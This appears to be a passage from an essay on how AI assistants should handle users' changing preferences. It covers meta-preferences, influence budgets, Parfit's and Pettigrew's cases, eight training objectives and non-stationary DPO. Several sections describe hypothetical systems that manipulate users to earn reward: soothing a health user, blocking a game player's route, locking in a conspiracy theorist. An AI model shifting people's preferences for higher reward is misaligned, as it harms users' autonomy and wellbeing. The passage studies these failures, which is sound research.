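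The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raise a related doubt. They argue that attempts to remove the mistakes from people's choices assume an inner rational agent with settled preferences, and that psychology gives little reason to believe in one. Treating the ideal as only a standard of consistency would avoid that assumption, but consistency often leaves several possibilities open, as it did for Hansson's diner.

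A more modest theory would count only the conclusions that every reasonable way of reflecting supports. Almost any informed user would object to answers that led them to ignore a treatable cancer. Questions about tone would have such a clear answer far less often, and someone would still have to decide which ways of reflecting are reasonable. The company also can't observe ideal reflection. It can only approximate it, for example by correcting the user's false beliefs, waiting until the user has slept, and presenting the considerations in different orders to see whether the user reaches the same verdict.

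### Preferences about preferences

Besides approving or disapproving of a particular change, people have standing views about what they want to want. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called these second-order desires. He described an addict who takes a drug because he craves it but wants not to act on the craving. A willing addict has the same craving and is content to act on it. In later work, Frankfurt argued that a preference is a person's own if they identify with it wholeheartedly.

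Meta-preferences are preferences about which preferences to have or about how one's preferences may change. Frankfurt's second-order desires are one kind. People who make the same choices can have different meta-preferences. Two users may both choose candour 40% of the time in June, while one is content with that and the other wishes they were braver.

Wholehearted identification isn't enough to show that a preference is acceptable, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who wears what her husband likes, moves to a new city for his job and counts her own interests as less important than his. Andrea Westlund points out that she seems to identify with her deference completely, so she passes Frankfurt's test. Many feminists therefore think the test is too weak, although others hold that a woman can autonomously accept a subordinate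 role.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that engineers need this information too. Existing technical remedies reduce a system's influence on preferences or penalise unnatural shifts. But some people welcome a shift that a recommender causes, and analysing causes alone cannot separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on mushroom dishes. A recipe service that kept this person's tastes exactly as they were would work against that wish.

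Ashton and Franklin distinguish between several kinds of meta-preference. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't (a guilty pleasure) without particularly wanting to lose the taste in future. Another kind is a wish about one's future tastes, like the one about mushrooms. People also care how a change happens, and may welcome a new taste they develop themselves but resent the same taste if someone manipulated them into it.

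Their main proposal is to ask for consent. If a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it could ask the user before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. Someone who watched a few musicals from the 1970s could then explain that this was a passing whim. The health assistant could likewise tell the user that it now expects them to prefer soothing answers, and ask whether they want that to continue.

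In their work on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues suggest that Facebook could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month and take the answer into account. They note that a platform's interests may directly conflict with such answers, and that acting on some meta-preferences could be ethically unacceptable. For instance, if a user wanted the assistant to make them too frightened ever to see a doctor, the company shouldn't act on that meta-preference.

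### Kanwal and Tran's conditions

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn ideas like these into constraints on training. A system would try to improve a person's well-being over a whole sequence of interactions, but only by means of policies that meet five conditions:

| Condition | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values below a limit |
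| Reflective endorsement | Keep the person's dissatisfaction, looking back from the end of the period, below a limit |
| Bounded influence | Keep the person's preferences close to the path they would follow under a baseline policy |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid increasing factual errors in the beliefs behind their preferences |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep the person's options open when it's unclear what they want |

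Kanwal and Tran call these conditions meta-preferences, but derive them from general claims about human psychology rather than from anyone's stated wishes. They present the conditions as one possible set and leave others to choose the limits and most of the measurements. Reflective endorsement expresses approval afterwards mathematically, so adaptive preferences are a problem for it too.

Bounded influence is the most precise of the five for present purposes. Let θₜ be the person's preferences at time t, π the system's policy and π₀ the baseline policy. The system's influence at time t is

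Δ(t) = d(average θₜ under π, average θₜ under π₀),

where d is a measure of distance and each average is over the ways things might go. The policy is admissible only if

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t.

B is a budget for the whole period, and δ_max is a limit for each step. For cases where nobody can observe θₜ, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the choices people would make in a fixed situation. The health company can therefore use the share of candid choices on its stored comparisons. Suppose this share fell steadily from 70% to 40% among users and from 70% to 62% among people waiting for the assistant, whom the company uses as the baseline.

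| Month | Waiting group | Users | Distance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 70.0% | 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| February | 68.4% | 64% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| March | 66.8% | 58% | 8.8 | 13.2 |
| April | 65.2% | 52% | 13.2 | 26.4 |
| May | 63.6% | 46% | 17.6 | 44.0 |
| June | 62.0% | 40% | 22.0 | 66.0 |

If δ_max is 10 points and B is 40, the assistant exceeds the per-step limit in April and the budget in May.

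The limit for each step restricts the distance from the baseline at that moment, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed. An assistant that pushed users 8 points below the baseline in February and held them there until June would meet both conditions, with a total of exactly 40, even though it moved them faster than the assistant in the table. To limit speed, the company would also have to cap the change in distance from one month to the next. The averages can also hide influence. If an assistant made a user equally likely to end up at 90% or 50%, when they would otherwise have stayed at 70%, the average would still be 70% and the measured influence would be zero.

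Even a perfect measure of how far a user's preferences move would not show whether they moved in a good direction. A user who moves 22 points because the assistant misled them uses up as much of the budget as one who moves 22 points because it honestly explained their test results. The condition on factual errors rules out the misleading answers, but it doesn't help when only the user's wants have changed. In their earlier work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues also treated shifts close to a chosen baseline as safe, and Ashton and Franklin's complaint about welcome shifts applies to both proposals.

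The baseline can be bad. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that limiting departures from the path without intervention isn't enough when that path involves harm such as addiction, discrimination or violence. If people would gradually give up on treatment without the assistant, an assistant that stayed within the limit would have to let most of that change happen. Kanwal and Tran allow other baselines, such as a human tutor for educational software, but choosing a better baseline requires a view about which changes are improvements.

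One could combine the limit on distance with the user's meta-preferences, so that a shift in a direction the user wants counts less toward the limit. But a system can shift meta-preferences too. Ashton and Franklin concede that under their own proposal, a recommender that had to respect users' meta-preferences could try to change those first and then change the preferences with apparent permission. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, since a nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But they also give chronic illness as an example of what can change meta-preferences, and many of the health assistant's users are ill.

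The company can make this harder by recording users' meta-preferences in January and counting any later change in them as part of the assistant's influence. Kanwal and Tran's θₜ can represent these changes because it includes a person's longer-term commitments. The limit would still apply equally to a user whom the assistant had talked into being less brave and one whom it had helped to become braver.

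### Asking the earlier, the later and the unexposed

The company can learn more by comparing users' answers with those of people still waiting for the assistant. Suppose that in January it asks everyone, "If you came to care less about knowing and more about staying calm, would you be glad?" In both groups, 30% say yes. In June, it asks everyone whether they would be glad to be that sort of person, and 75% of users and 35% of the people still waiting say yes. Approval rose 45 points among users and 5 points among those waiting, so by the subtraction the company used to estimate the assistant's influence, the assistant accounts for 40 of the 45 points. Users' June approval is poor evidence that the change was acceptable, because the assistant produced most of that approval.

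If 70% of the waiting group had instead said yes in June, most of the new approval would have developed without the assistant, probably because six months of illness had taught people something or changed what they cared about. The objections people made in January would then be weak evidence against the change itself, though users might still object to how the assistant brought it about.

| January view of the change | Users in June | Waiting group in June | What follows |
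|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Approve | No objection from endorsement, but deception or pressure would still be one |
| Object | Approve | Approve | The objection probably faded for reasons other than the assistant |
| Object | Approve | Object | The assistant probably produced the approval, which should count for little |
| Approve | Object | Either | Users regret what they had welcomed, and the company should help them reverse it |
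| Object | Object | Either | Nobody who has the new preference defends it, and the company should help users reverse it |

These verdicts apply to groups. The company can't observe how an individual user would have answered without the assistant, so it can only compare that user's January and June answers and use the group results to estimate how much of the difference the assistant might explain. Even so, a user who objected in January and still objects in June has given the company a good reason to help them change back, whatever other users think.

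The hardest row to interpret is the one in which only the exposed users approve. People who have never received soothing answers may be missing something, as Daniel was before he could hear what was good about jazz. The company could give a random half of these users candid but kind answers for a month, wherever this is medically safe, and then ask both halves again whether they approve. If approval fell from 75% to 45% in that half and stayed at 75% in the other, much of it had depended on the soothing answers continuing. If it stayed at 75% in both, the users might have learned something that the people still waiting couldn't know, or the change might have become harder to undo.

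## Choosing which of a person's changing preferences to serve

Suppose the health assistant's user asks it in January to tell them the full truth about their health, even if they later beg it not to. A doctor then honestly explains that the condition is mild, and the user gets used to living with it. By June, they ask for gentler answers and are content to want them. The change was legitimate, but the company still has to decide which request to honour.

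### The Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit described a similar conflict in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016). A young Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He has socialist ideals and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he asks her to promise that she never will, even if he later asks her to. If he loses his ideals, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and to treat the man who asks as someone else.

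Suppose he does ask, at fifty, after long and honest thought. *Parfit and the Russians* introduces the case as an example of how Parfit's account of personal identity affects promising. Normally, only the person who received a promise can release you from it. If the man of fifty is a different self, he can't release his wife any more than a stranger could, and she should refuse.

But the idea that the older man is a different self also weakens the young man's claim. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) argues that identity over time consists in physical and psychological continuity, which comes in degrees, and that past commitments bind a person less when the connections are weak. The earlier preference doesn't win just because it came first, whether or not the two men are the same person. If the older man is someone else, the young man gave away another person's land, and if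 he is the same person, he can change his mind about his own property and release his wife from her promise.

People probably sympathize with the young man partly because they approve of what he wants. If he had bound himself never to give anything to the peasants and then become generous at fifty, far fewer people would want his wife to hold him to it.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives several cases in which earlier preferences matter to different degrees. Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but has lost all interest in music and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. Her old ambition seems a poor reason to join the band. Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the rides today, but would not enjoy them at that age.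 Fernando's case is closest to the nobleman's. He can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but he expects that once he retires he will want his children to have the money.

The nobleman and Fernando foresaw their later preferences and decided against them in advance. The health assistant's user did so to some extent, and Blandine never did. The user's January request has more force if they knew that they avoid bad news when frightened and wanted protection from that, and less if they made it because they thought the condition was serious.

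Carroll and colleagues describe the same problem for an AI assistant. Alice asks it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order some. The assistant is in the position of the nobleman's wife, except that it might have caused the change itself. If training rewards the assistant for Alice's eventual satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health because that earns more reward than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up eating badly and feeling fine about it, which would have horrified her at the start.

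### Averaging over a person's selves

Rather than pick one of a person's selves, Pettigrew suggests treating a person as a collective whose members have different values. The person should choose the option with the highest weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves:

U(option) = w_past × u_past + w_present × u_present + w_future × u_future,

where the weights add up to 1.

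One of his examples is Aneri, who can become either a conservation officer or a police officer. The conservation job suits her present values. Police work would frustrate her now, but it would lead her to value conformity more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation does today. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her past and present selves both give conservation 7 and police work 3. If she chooses conservation, her values stay the same, so her future self also gives it 7. If she joins the police, her future self gives police work 8. If her past, present and future selves have weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the weighted average is 7 for conservation and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5 for police work. She should join the police only if her future self's weight exceeds 0.8.

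This assumes that the selves use the same scale. If the future police officer expressed the same satisfaction as 16 instead of 8, the same weights would give police work 8.2, and Aneri should join. A utility function has no natural unit, so neither self's preferences determine which number is right. Pettigrew's book devotes a chapter to this problem. One proposed solution, the zero-one rule, sets each self's worst option at 0 and best at 1, but then a self who barely cares counts as much as one who cares intensely.

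The main difficulty is choosing the weights. Suppose Fernando always gives a weight of 0.6 to his present self and 0.4 to his other self. At forty, he scores the charity at 10 and his children at 4. After he retires, these scores will reverse.

| When he decides | Average for the charity | Average for his children |
|---|---|---|
| At forty | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 |
| After retiring | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 |

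At forty Fernando chooses the charity, and after retiring he would reverse the decision if he could, although he followed the same rule both times and learned nothing new. Carroll and colleagues object that if people reassess the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights could lead to inconsistent plans. Pettigrew argues that people whose preferences leave them open to exploitation aren't necessarily irrational. This may be a good defence of Fernando, but it is less helpful to a company, which has to train its assistant on something and would like the assistant to follow through on its plans.

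Carroll and colleagues also doubt that weights and utilities are separate, because a person's present preferences may already include a view about how much their future self should count. The nobleman's did, since he wanted his later self to count for nothing.

If the health company uses a weighted average that gives later selves any weight, its assistant can also raise that average by turning users into people who rate everything highly.

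### Normative ambiguity and eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences a system should serve. They use the model used earlier to define influence, in which a person's state θ can change and each state has its own reward function. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of the system's policy π when every step is scored with the reward function for θ, including steps at which the person is in another state. A state is reachable if at least one policy could produce it. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy maximises EU_θ(π) for every reachable θ.

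The health assistant's situation is ambiguous if the user would choose candid answers for the whole period when asked in January, but soothing ones when asked in June. It wouldn't be ambiguous if, in both months, the user cared only that the assistant mention a growing lump.

A training objective has to settle the ambiguity somehow. In the table, rₜ(θ) is the reward a person in state θ would give to step t. The person is in state θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end. The policy of doing nothing is π₀.

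| Objective | What the best policy maximises | Reason for it | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ rₜ(θₜ) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Changing people into ones who give higher rewards |
| Final reward | Σ rₜ(θ_H) | People often judge best when looking back | The system can produce the judge it wants |
| Initial reward | Σ rₜ(θ₀) | A system that ignores later preferences seems to have no reason to change them | Lock-in, and sometimes influence anyway |
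| Natural-shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ given π₀) × rₜ(θ) | People should be free to change as they would have without the system | No help in improving on that path, and sometimes influence away from it |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ rₜ(θₜ), using only policies that leave the person's development as it would be under π₀ | It rules out influence directly | Often leaves nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | rₜ(θₜ), one step at a time | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Influence that pays off at once, and weaker performance |
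| Privileged reward | Σ rₜ(θ*) for one chosen state θ* | Some state may be the right one to judge from | Someone has to choose θ*, and serving it can lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | No single sum; every reachable θ must rate the policy at least as high as doing nothing | No version of the person should be worse off because the system exists | Often permits only doing nothing |

Several of these objectives roughly match existing practice under simplifying assumptions, as the real-time objective does in recommender systems. A company that learns a preference model once and trains against it for long conversations is serving initial preferences. Ordinary training on human feedback could count as serving final preferences if each word is a step, because the rater judges the whole answer after it could have persuaded them. It could also count as myopic if each answer is a step, because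 the system considers only the next answer.

### The reluctant poet

Serving a person's initial preferences can lead them into a life they would dislike, though it may look like the safest choice because a system gains nothing from changing θ if only θ₀ counts. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

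In their example, Derek gives each step of that unhappy life a score of −10. Suppose each step is a year, his ambitious self gives each year as a poet a score of 10, and both selves give every other year 0. The assistant spends one year getting him started, and he then writes poetry for four years.

| Policy | Total by Derek's initial preferences | Total by his preferences at the time |
|---|---|---|
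| Encourage poetry | 40 | −40 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

An assistant trained on his initial preferences encourages the poetry, which destroys those preferences, and then keeps encouraging him while he hates it. As in earlier examples, the assistant influences him even though it gains nothing from changing his mind. If he rated each year −1,000 instead, the assistant would do the same.

Derek didn't ask anyone to keep him writing after he no longer wanted to, though the nobleman did make a request of that kind. One could defend the assistant on the grounds that Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, but accepting unhappiness isn't the same as making such a request.

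The final-reward objective gives an even stranger result, since the best policy is to encourage Derek until the last step and then stop. He gives up poetry, recovers his ambition and approves in retrospect of the years he hated at the time.

Another of their examples is closer to health advice. A man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant that serves his initial preferences makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so he drinks two. Under his initial preferences, his reward rises from −1 to 0 because he now drinks the right amount. Under his new preferences, it is −5 because he still drinks too little and is anxious as well.

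Serving initial preferences can also cause lock-in, here of one person rather than a population. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the policy that best serves those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to win him back if he loses interest. A therapy chatbot that learned its scores from someone who endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought might likewise keep encouraging those patterns, when the person would have come to question them on their own.

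Carroll and colleagues also consider a cooking game in which doing a task makes a player like it more. A player who enjoys only delivering finished plates wanders across the kitchen and could carry an onion back to the pot with almost no extra effort. This would raise the team's score but also make the player like carrying onions more. A robot that serves the player's initial preferences therefore has an incentive to block the way to the pot.

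A robot that serves real-time preferences has the opposite incentive. Each dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes onions has more to enjoy than one who likes plates. The robot can block the plates until the player gives up and learns to like onions.

Retraining doesn't necessarily end lock-in. When the company asks about the person's preferences again, they may sincerely request more of the same because the system has kept them as they were. If the health assistant's preference model from June matches the one from January, the user's preferences could have been stable anyway, or months of candid answers could have stopped them from changing.

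### Serving later, current or natural preferences

Judging outcomes by a person's final preferences instead of their initial ones avoids lock-in but no longer protects the earlier self. Under the real-time objective, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist took three steps to become worthwhile. Under the final objective, one step is enough, because the Bob who results from seeing conspiracy theories gives that step 100, while the original Bob would give it 10 if the system did nothing.

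Judging results by the preferences a person would have developed without the system allows for change that the system didn't direct, but it doesn't stop the system from changing the person's actual preferences. Derek would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, so this objective judges every year by his ambitious preferences, and the best policy still makes him a poet.

The constrained objective adds that requirement. It would leave Derek and Bob alone, but it would also prevent a tutor from getting a bored student interested in chemistry. In all five examples that Carroll and colleagues compare in full, it selects whatever counts as doing nothing.

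A myopic system can still change people for immediate gain, as the clickbait example showed. The natural-shifts objective also handles clickbait badly. Readers who have never seen clickbait trust headlines, and a system that keeps using those preferences to judge what to show them will continue to show them clickbait after they have stopped trusting it.

A privileged state θ* could be the person's state after ideal reflection, but the company would still have to decide which way of reflecting counts as ideal. Even a good choice of θ* may not protect that state. For example, if someone decided that Derek's ambitious self was his true one, serving that self would still turn him into the unhappy poet.

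### What every version of the person would accept

Instead of choosing a judge, ParetoUD looks for policies that suit all of them. A policy π is unambiguously desirable, which is what "UD" stands for, if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ.

Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy would be better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the others.

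In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses a related problem in public policy. Governments sometimes "nudge" people, steering their choices without forbidding anything. One test of a nudge is whether the people it affects judge that it made them better off, but if the nudge changes their values, they may approve only because of that change. Carroll and colleagues report that Pettigrew would require approval both before and after the nudge, and they describe their own condition as a generalisation of his to long sequences of actions.

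ParetoUD can permit influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system can persuade them to do either. As a cook, Taylor would prefer having become a cook, and as a teacher, having become a teacher, so the situation is normatively ambiguous. But every version of Taylor thinks that remaining stuck is worst, so ParetoUD permits the system to encourage either career. It also avoids the problem with Aneri's scale, because each self only compares the system's policy with doing nothing, and doubling all of a self's numbers doesn't change which one that self prefers.

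The difficulty with ParetoUD is that every reachable self has a veto. Bob's original self rejects any exposure to conspiracy theories, so ParetoUD permits none. The woman with the AI personal trainer rejects being nudged to exercise when she is tired, so ParetoUD permits no nudges, even though she would be glad of them afterwards.

Under ParetoUD, even selves that never come to exist can veto a policy, because a state counts as reachable if any policy could produce it, including one that nobody would ever use. If an assistant could manipulate a user into hating all medical advice, that possible version of the user could veto even ordinary advice about taking a prescribed drug. A more persuasive system may therefore have fewer permitted policies, because it can produce more kinds of people who would object. The company could exclude states that only manipulation would produce, but it would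 then have to judge separately which changes are legitimate, which ParetoUD was meant to avoid.

### What each objective recommends for the health assistant

Suppose the user is always in one of two states, wanting to know or wanting calm, and each month rates what the assistant does out of ten. If the assistant gives no answer, the user asks their doctor instead.

| User's state | Candid answer | Soothing answer | No answer |
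|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to know | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Wants calm | 3 | 8 | 4 |

In January, the user wants to know. In the month after a candid answer they want to know, and in the month after a soothing one they want calm. If the assistant never answered, they would want to know until March and want calm from April, as they got used to their illness. These are the best policies for January to June:

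| Objective | Best policy | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Soothing answers throughout | The user gives 3 in January and 8 in every later month, a total of 43 |
| Final | Soothing answers throughout | The user ends up wanting calm and gives all six months 8, a total of 48 |
| Initial | Candid answers throughout | The January user gives each month 6, a total of 36 |
| Natural-shifts | Candid until March, then soothing | This fits what the user would have wanted without the assistant |
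| Constrained real-time | Candid in January and February, nothing in March, then soothing | A candid answer in March would delay the user's change |
| Myopic | Candid answers throughout | Each candid answer leaves the user wanting another |
| Privileged | Candid or soothing throughout | It depends on which state the company chooses |
| ParetoUD | Two, three or four candid answers, the rest soothing | Both states give this at least the 24 points they give to no answers |

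The initial and myopic objectives keep the user wanting candour in June, although the illness alone would have changed their mind by April. The real-time and final objectives bring the change forward to February. The natural-shifts policy seems the most sensible if the natural change is legitimate, but it still influences the user. Because of its candid answer in March, the user still wants to know in April, when the soothing answers start. The constrained policy avoids this influence by sending the user to the doctor in March, but avoiding influence would be an odd reason for an assistant to stop answering questions.

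ParetoUD's recommendation depends heavily on the alternative. If the user rated the doctor 5 instead of 4 in both states, doing nothing would be worth 30. A user who wants to know would then require at least four candid answers out of six, and one who wants calm would accept at most three. Including months without an answer wouldn't meet both requirements, so the assistant could never answer, even though each version of the user prefers one of its answers to the doctor's.

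Real users have more than two states, and the company would have to estimate their ratings, how the assistant's answers change them and what would happen without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues assume all of this is known. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing an objective remains difficult even when the person's preferences are fully known.

### Whether some objective could avoid both problems

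Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples show that each objective can fail, but not that it usually does. They judge that the real-time objective behaves well in the Derek and clickbait examples, though they say readers may dispute this. The eight objectives also don't cover every possible one.

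They also make a more general argument. Bob's example and the personal trainer's have identical numbers, so any rule that uses only the numbers must recommend the same thing in both. Someone who thinks that the trainer should nudge the tired woman, but that the recommender should leave Bob alone, can't accept any such rule, including a ninth objective of the same kind.

The argument has less force against a rule that uses more information. The woman may have hired the trainer to push her when she was tired, whereas Bob never asked anyone to show him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express meta-preferences. A model that also recorded these, along with how each change came about, could treat the two cases differently. They reply that collecting everything relevant would be very hard, which is probably true. Even with that information,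 the company would still have to decide what counts as a good reason for influence. The argument therefore shows that the company can't make this decision from the numbers alone, but not that every way of making it is equally bad.

They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. A friend can encourage a shy person to come to a party without working out what every future version of that person would think. Societies also make collective decisions, even though theorists have proved that no method of combining people's preferences has every property one might want. Similarly, an assistant may only need to be acceptable rather than optimal.

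The comparison has limits. A friend usually knows the person well, has modest powers of persuasion and can be wrong about only a few people, whereas an assistant applies what it learned in training to everyone who uses it. Training also optimises for a score harder than friends usually pursue any one goal. Many of the failures above come from policies that are exactly optimal, so a company that can't find a flawless objective could reduce the damage by optimising a reasonable one less strongly, for example with a larger penalty for departing from the assistant's starting behaviour. This would also lose some of the benefit.

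The company could train its assistant to treat the user who asked in January for the full truth and in June for gentler answers as a good doctor would treat a patient who did the same. Before following either request, the doctor would remind the patient of what they said in January, ask whether they still want it, and explain what gentler answers would leave out. If the patient still preferred gentleness, the doctor would adjust their tone and level of detail, but would still mention anything that needed treatment. A user who in January had meant to bind themselves as firmly as the nobleman would still have grounds to complain. For such users, the company could ask in January whether a later change of mind should count, and under what conditions.

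## Updating the preference model and testing that it still tracks

Once the company has decided which preferences to serve, it has to fit the preference model to them and check that the model stays accurate as the user changes. The several ways to do this differ mainly in how they treat old choices. The best one depends on why the user's predicted preference for candour fell from 70% to 40%.

### Which update suits which cause

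| Update | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the January model | Careless choices, an unlucky training run, or a change that the assistant may have caused | Lock-in, if the company never revisits the decision |
| Retrain on all the choices so far | New questions or blunter answers, with the same underlying preference | Averaging an old preference with a new one |
| Use only a recent window of choices | A sudden change with a known date, such as an honest talk with a doctor | Too few choices to learn from |
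| Keep all the choices but give recent ones more weight | A new want that develops gradually | Being always somewhat out of date |
| Infer the preference afresh from a few recent choices | A passing mood or tiredness | Mistaking a few odd choices for a preference |
| Ask again once the consequences are clear | Approval that rested on a false expectation | Later judgements that the assistant has also influenced |

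If new customers moved the shared part of the score, the company can hold that part fixed and refit only the user's own part.

The best evidence for retraining on all the comparisons collected so far comes from Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They repeatedly collected comparisons of a small assistant's latest answers, retrained the preference model and trained the assistant again. Over four rounds, pooling all the comparisons worked far better than using only the latest batch. But they used a larger preference model in place of human raters, and its rankings never changed, so old comparisons were as informative as new ones. The result therefore supports pooling when the assistant's answers have changed but the user's preferences haven't.

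A window that starts on the day of the doctor's appointment discards more data than necessary. The appointment changed the user's estimate of the chance that candour helps, but not the value of the help or the distress of a candid answer. A company that models these three separately can start the first afresh and keep using the January choices for the other two.

### Lag and noise

Giving recent choices more weight makes the estimate more current but also noisier. Suppose the user's score gap falls steadily by 0.02 a period, and the company gets one noisy measurement of it each period. It averages the measurements, giving one that is k periods old a weight proportional to γᵏ, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. Then

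mean age of the data = γ / (1 − γ)

lag = 0.02 × mean age

effective sample = (1 + γ) / (1 − γ).

The effective sample is the number of equally weighted measurements that would give an equally precise average. The last column assumes that each measurement has a standard deviation of 1.

| Discount | Mean age | Lag | Effective sample | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 periods | 0.38 | 39 | 0.16 |
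| 0.8 | 4 periods | 0.08 | 9 | 0.33 |

When the real gap reaches −0.41, the user will choose candour 40% of the time. The average with a discount of 0.95 is typically still around −0.03, which gives a prediction of 49%. With a discount of 0.8, the typical prediction is 42%, but noise could easily move it to 34% or 50%.

Adding the squared lag to the squared standard deviation gives the average squared error, which is 0.17 for a discount of 0.95 and 0.12 for 0.8. The faster discount is better here, and about 0.89 would be better still. If each measurement had a standard deviation of 2, the errors would be 0.25 and 0.45, and the slower discount would be better. A user who answers few questions therefore needs a slower discount than one who answers many, even if both are changing at the same speed.

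Under steady drift, a 39-period window is equivalent to a discount of 0.95, since both have a mean data age of 19 periods and an effective sample size of 39. But ten periods after a sudden change, new data make up 40% of the discounted average and only 26% of the window. After 39 periods, the window contains no data from before the change, while old data still have 14% of the weight in the discounted average.

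The company won't know the drift rate in advance, but it can fit several models to the choices up to May, each discounting older choices at a different rate, and see which best predicts the choices made in June.

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) uses very short windows. People rate a system continuously as it acts, and the method compares only ratings given within the same five seconds, assuming that a rater's standard stays roughly constant for that long. It counts differences below 5% of the rating range as no preference. Comparing ratings within windows works well when a rater becomes stricter, but it doesn't help when the rater comes to want something else, because the method trains one model on the comparisons from all the windows.

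### Non-Stationary DPO

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply discounting to language models. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on people's comparisons without fitting a separate preference model. DPO works because, at the best solution of the usual training objective, an answer's score can be read off from how much training changed its probability:

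r(x, a) = τ × ln(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) + a constant for each question.

Here π(a|x) is the trained assistant's probability of giving answer a to question x, π_ref is the starting system's probability, and τ, which earlier sections called β, is the strength of the penalty for departing from π_ref. If the health assistant goes from giving candid answers half the time to 85% of the time with τ at 0.5, the implied gap is 0.5 × ln(0.85 / 0.15), or about 0.87. This matches January's gap of 0.85, apart from rounding.

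Ordinary DPO assumes that the scores never change, so it treats a candid choice in January and a soothing one in June as noise around a single preference. Son and colleagues let the scores in the Bradley–Terry model depend on the time t:

P(a preferred to a′ at time t) = σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, a′, t)).

Their method, Non-Stationary DPO, estimates only the scores at the present time T. It minimises

−Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × ln σ(h),

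where the sum is over the comparisons, t is the time of each one, and h is the implied gap between the chosen and rejected answers. With γ at 0.95, a comparison 20 steps older than the newest counts 36% as much. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

The theory limits the method's regret, which is how far the trained assistant's average score, judged by current preferences, falls short of the best available policy's. With γ set to 1 − √(B/(dT)), the regret is, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms, at most

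d × √B × n^(−1/4).

Here n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features that determine the scores, and B is an upper limit on how far the true preferences move over the whole period, whether they drift or jump. If B stays the same, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods that assume fixed preferences.

The guarantee holds only if the scores are a weighted sum of known features, every time step has some data, the starting system's answers are varied enough, and the company knows B. If preferences drift steadily, B and n both grow in proportion to the number of time steps. The bound then increases with more data, so it guarantees nothing about steady drift over the long run, although the method may still work well.

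Son and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with drift they created themselves, so they knew the true preferences. The data had 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33, and then stayed fixed again. At step 101, ordinary DPO predicted the preferences worst. Non-Stationary DPO kept its accuracy above 80% for discounts from 0.5 to 0.97. The theory's formula would give a discount of about 0.94. A sliding window of 33 steps, which covers only the final stable stretch, eventually did about as well but needed more training. Longer windows did worse because they included outdated comparisons.

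The researchers also trained Llama-2-7b, a language model with seven billion parameters, on three kinds of drift:

| What changed | Comparisons | Result for Non-Stationary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Survey opinions, from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | 10,000 | Accuracy above 60%, against about 55% for methods that ignore time |
| The preference model that labelled the data, at step 51, 66 or 81 | 10,000 | Accuracy stayed above 50%, even when every label reversed |
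| The labelling rule, from helpfulness to safety | 15,000 | More than 10 points better than DPO when the change was gradual |

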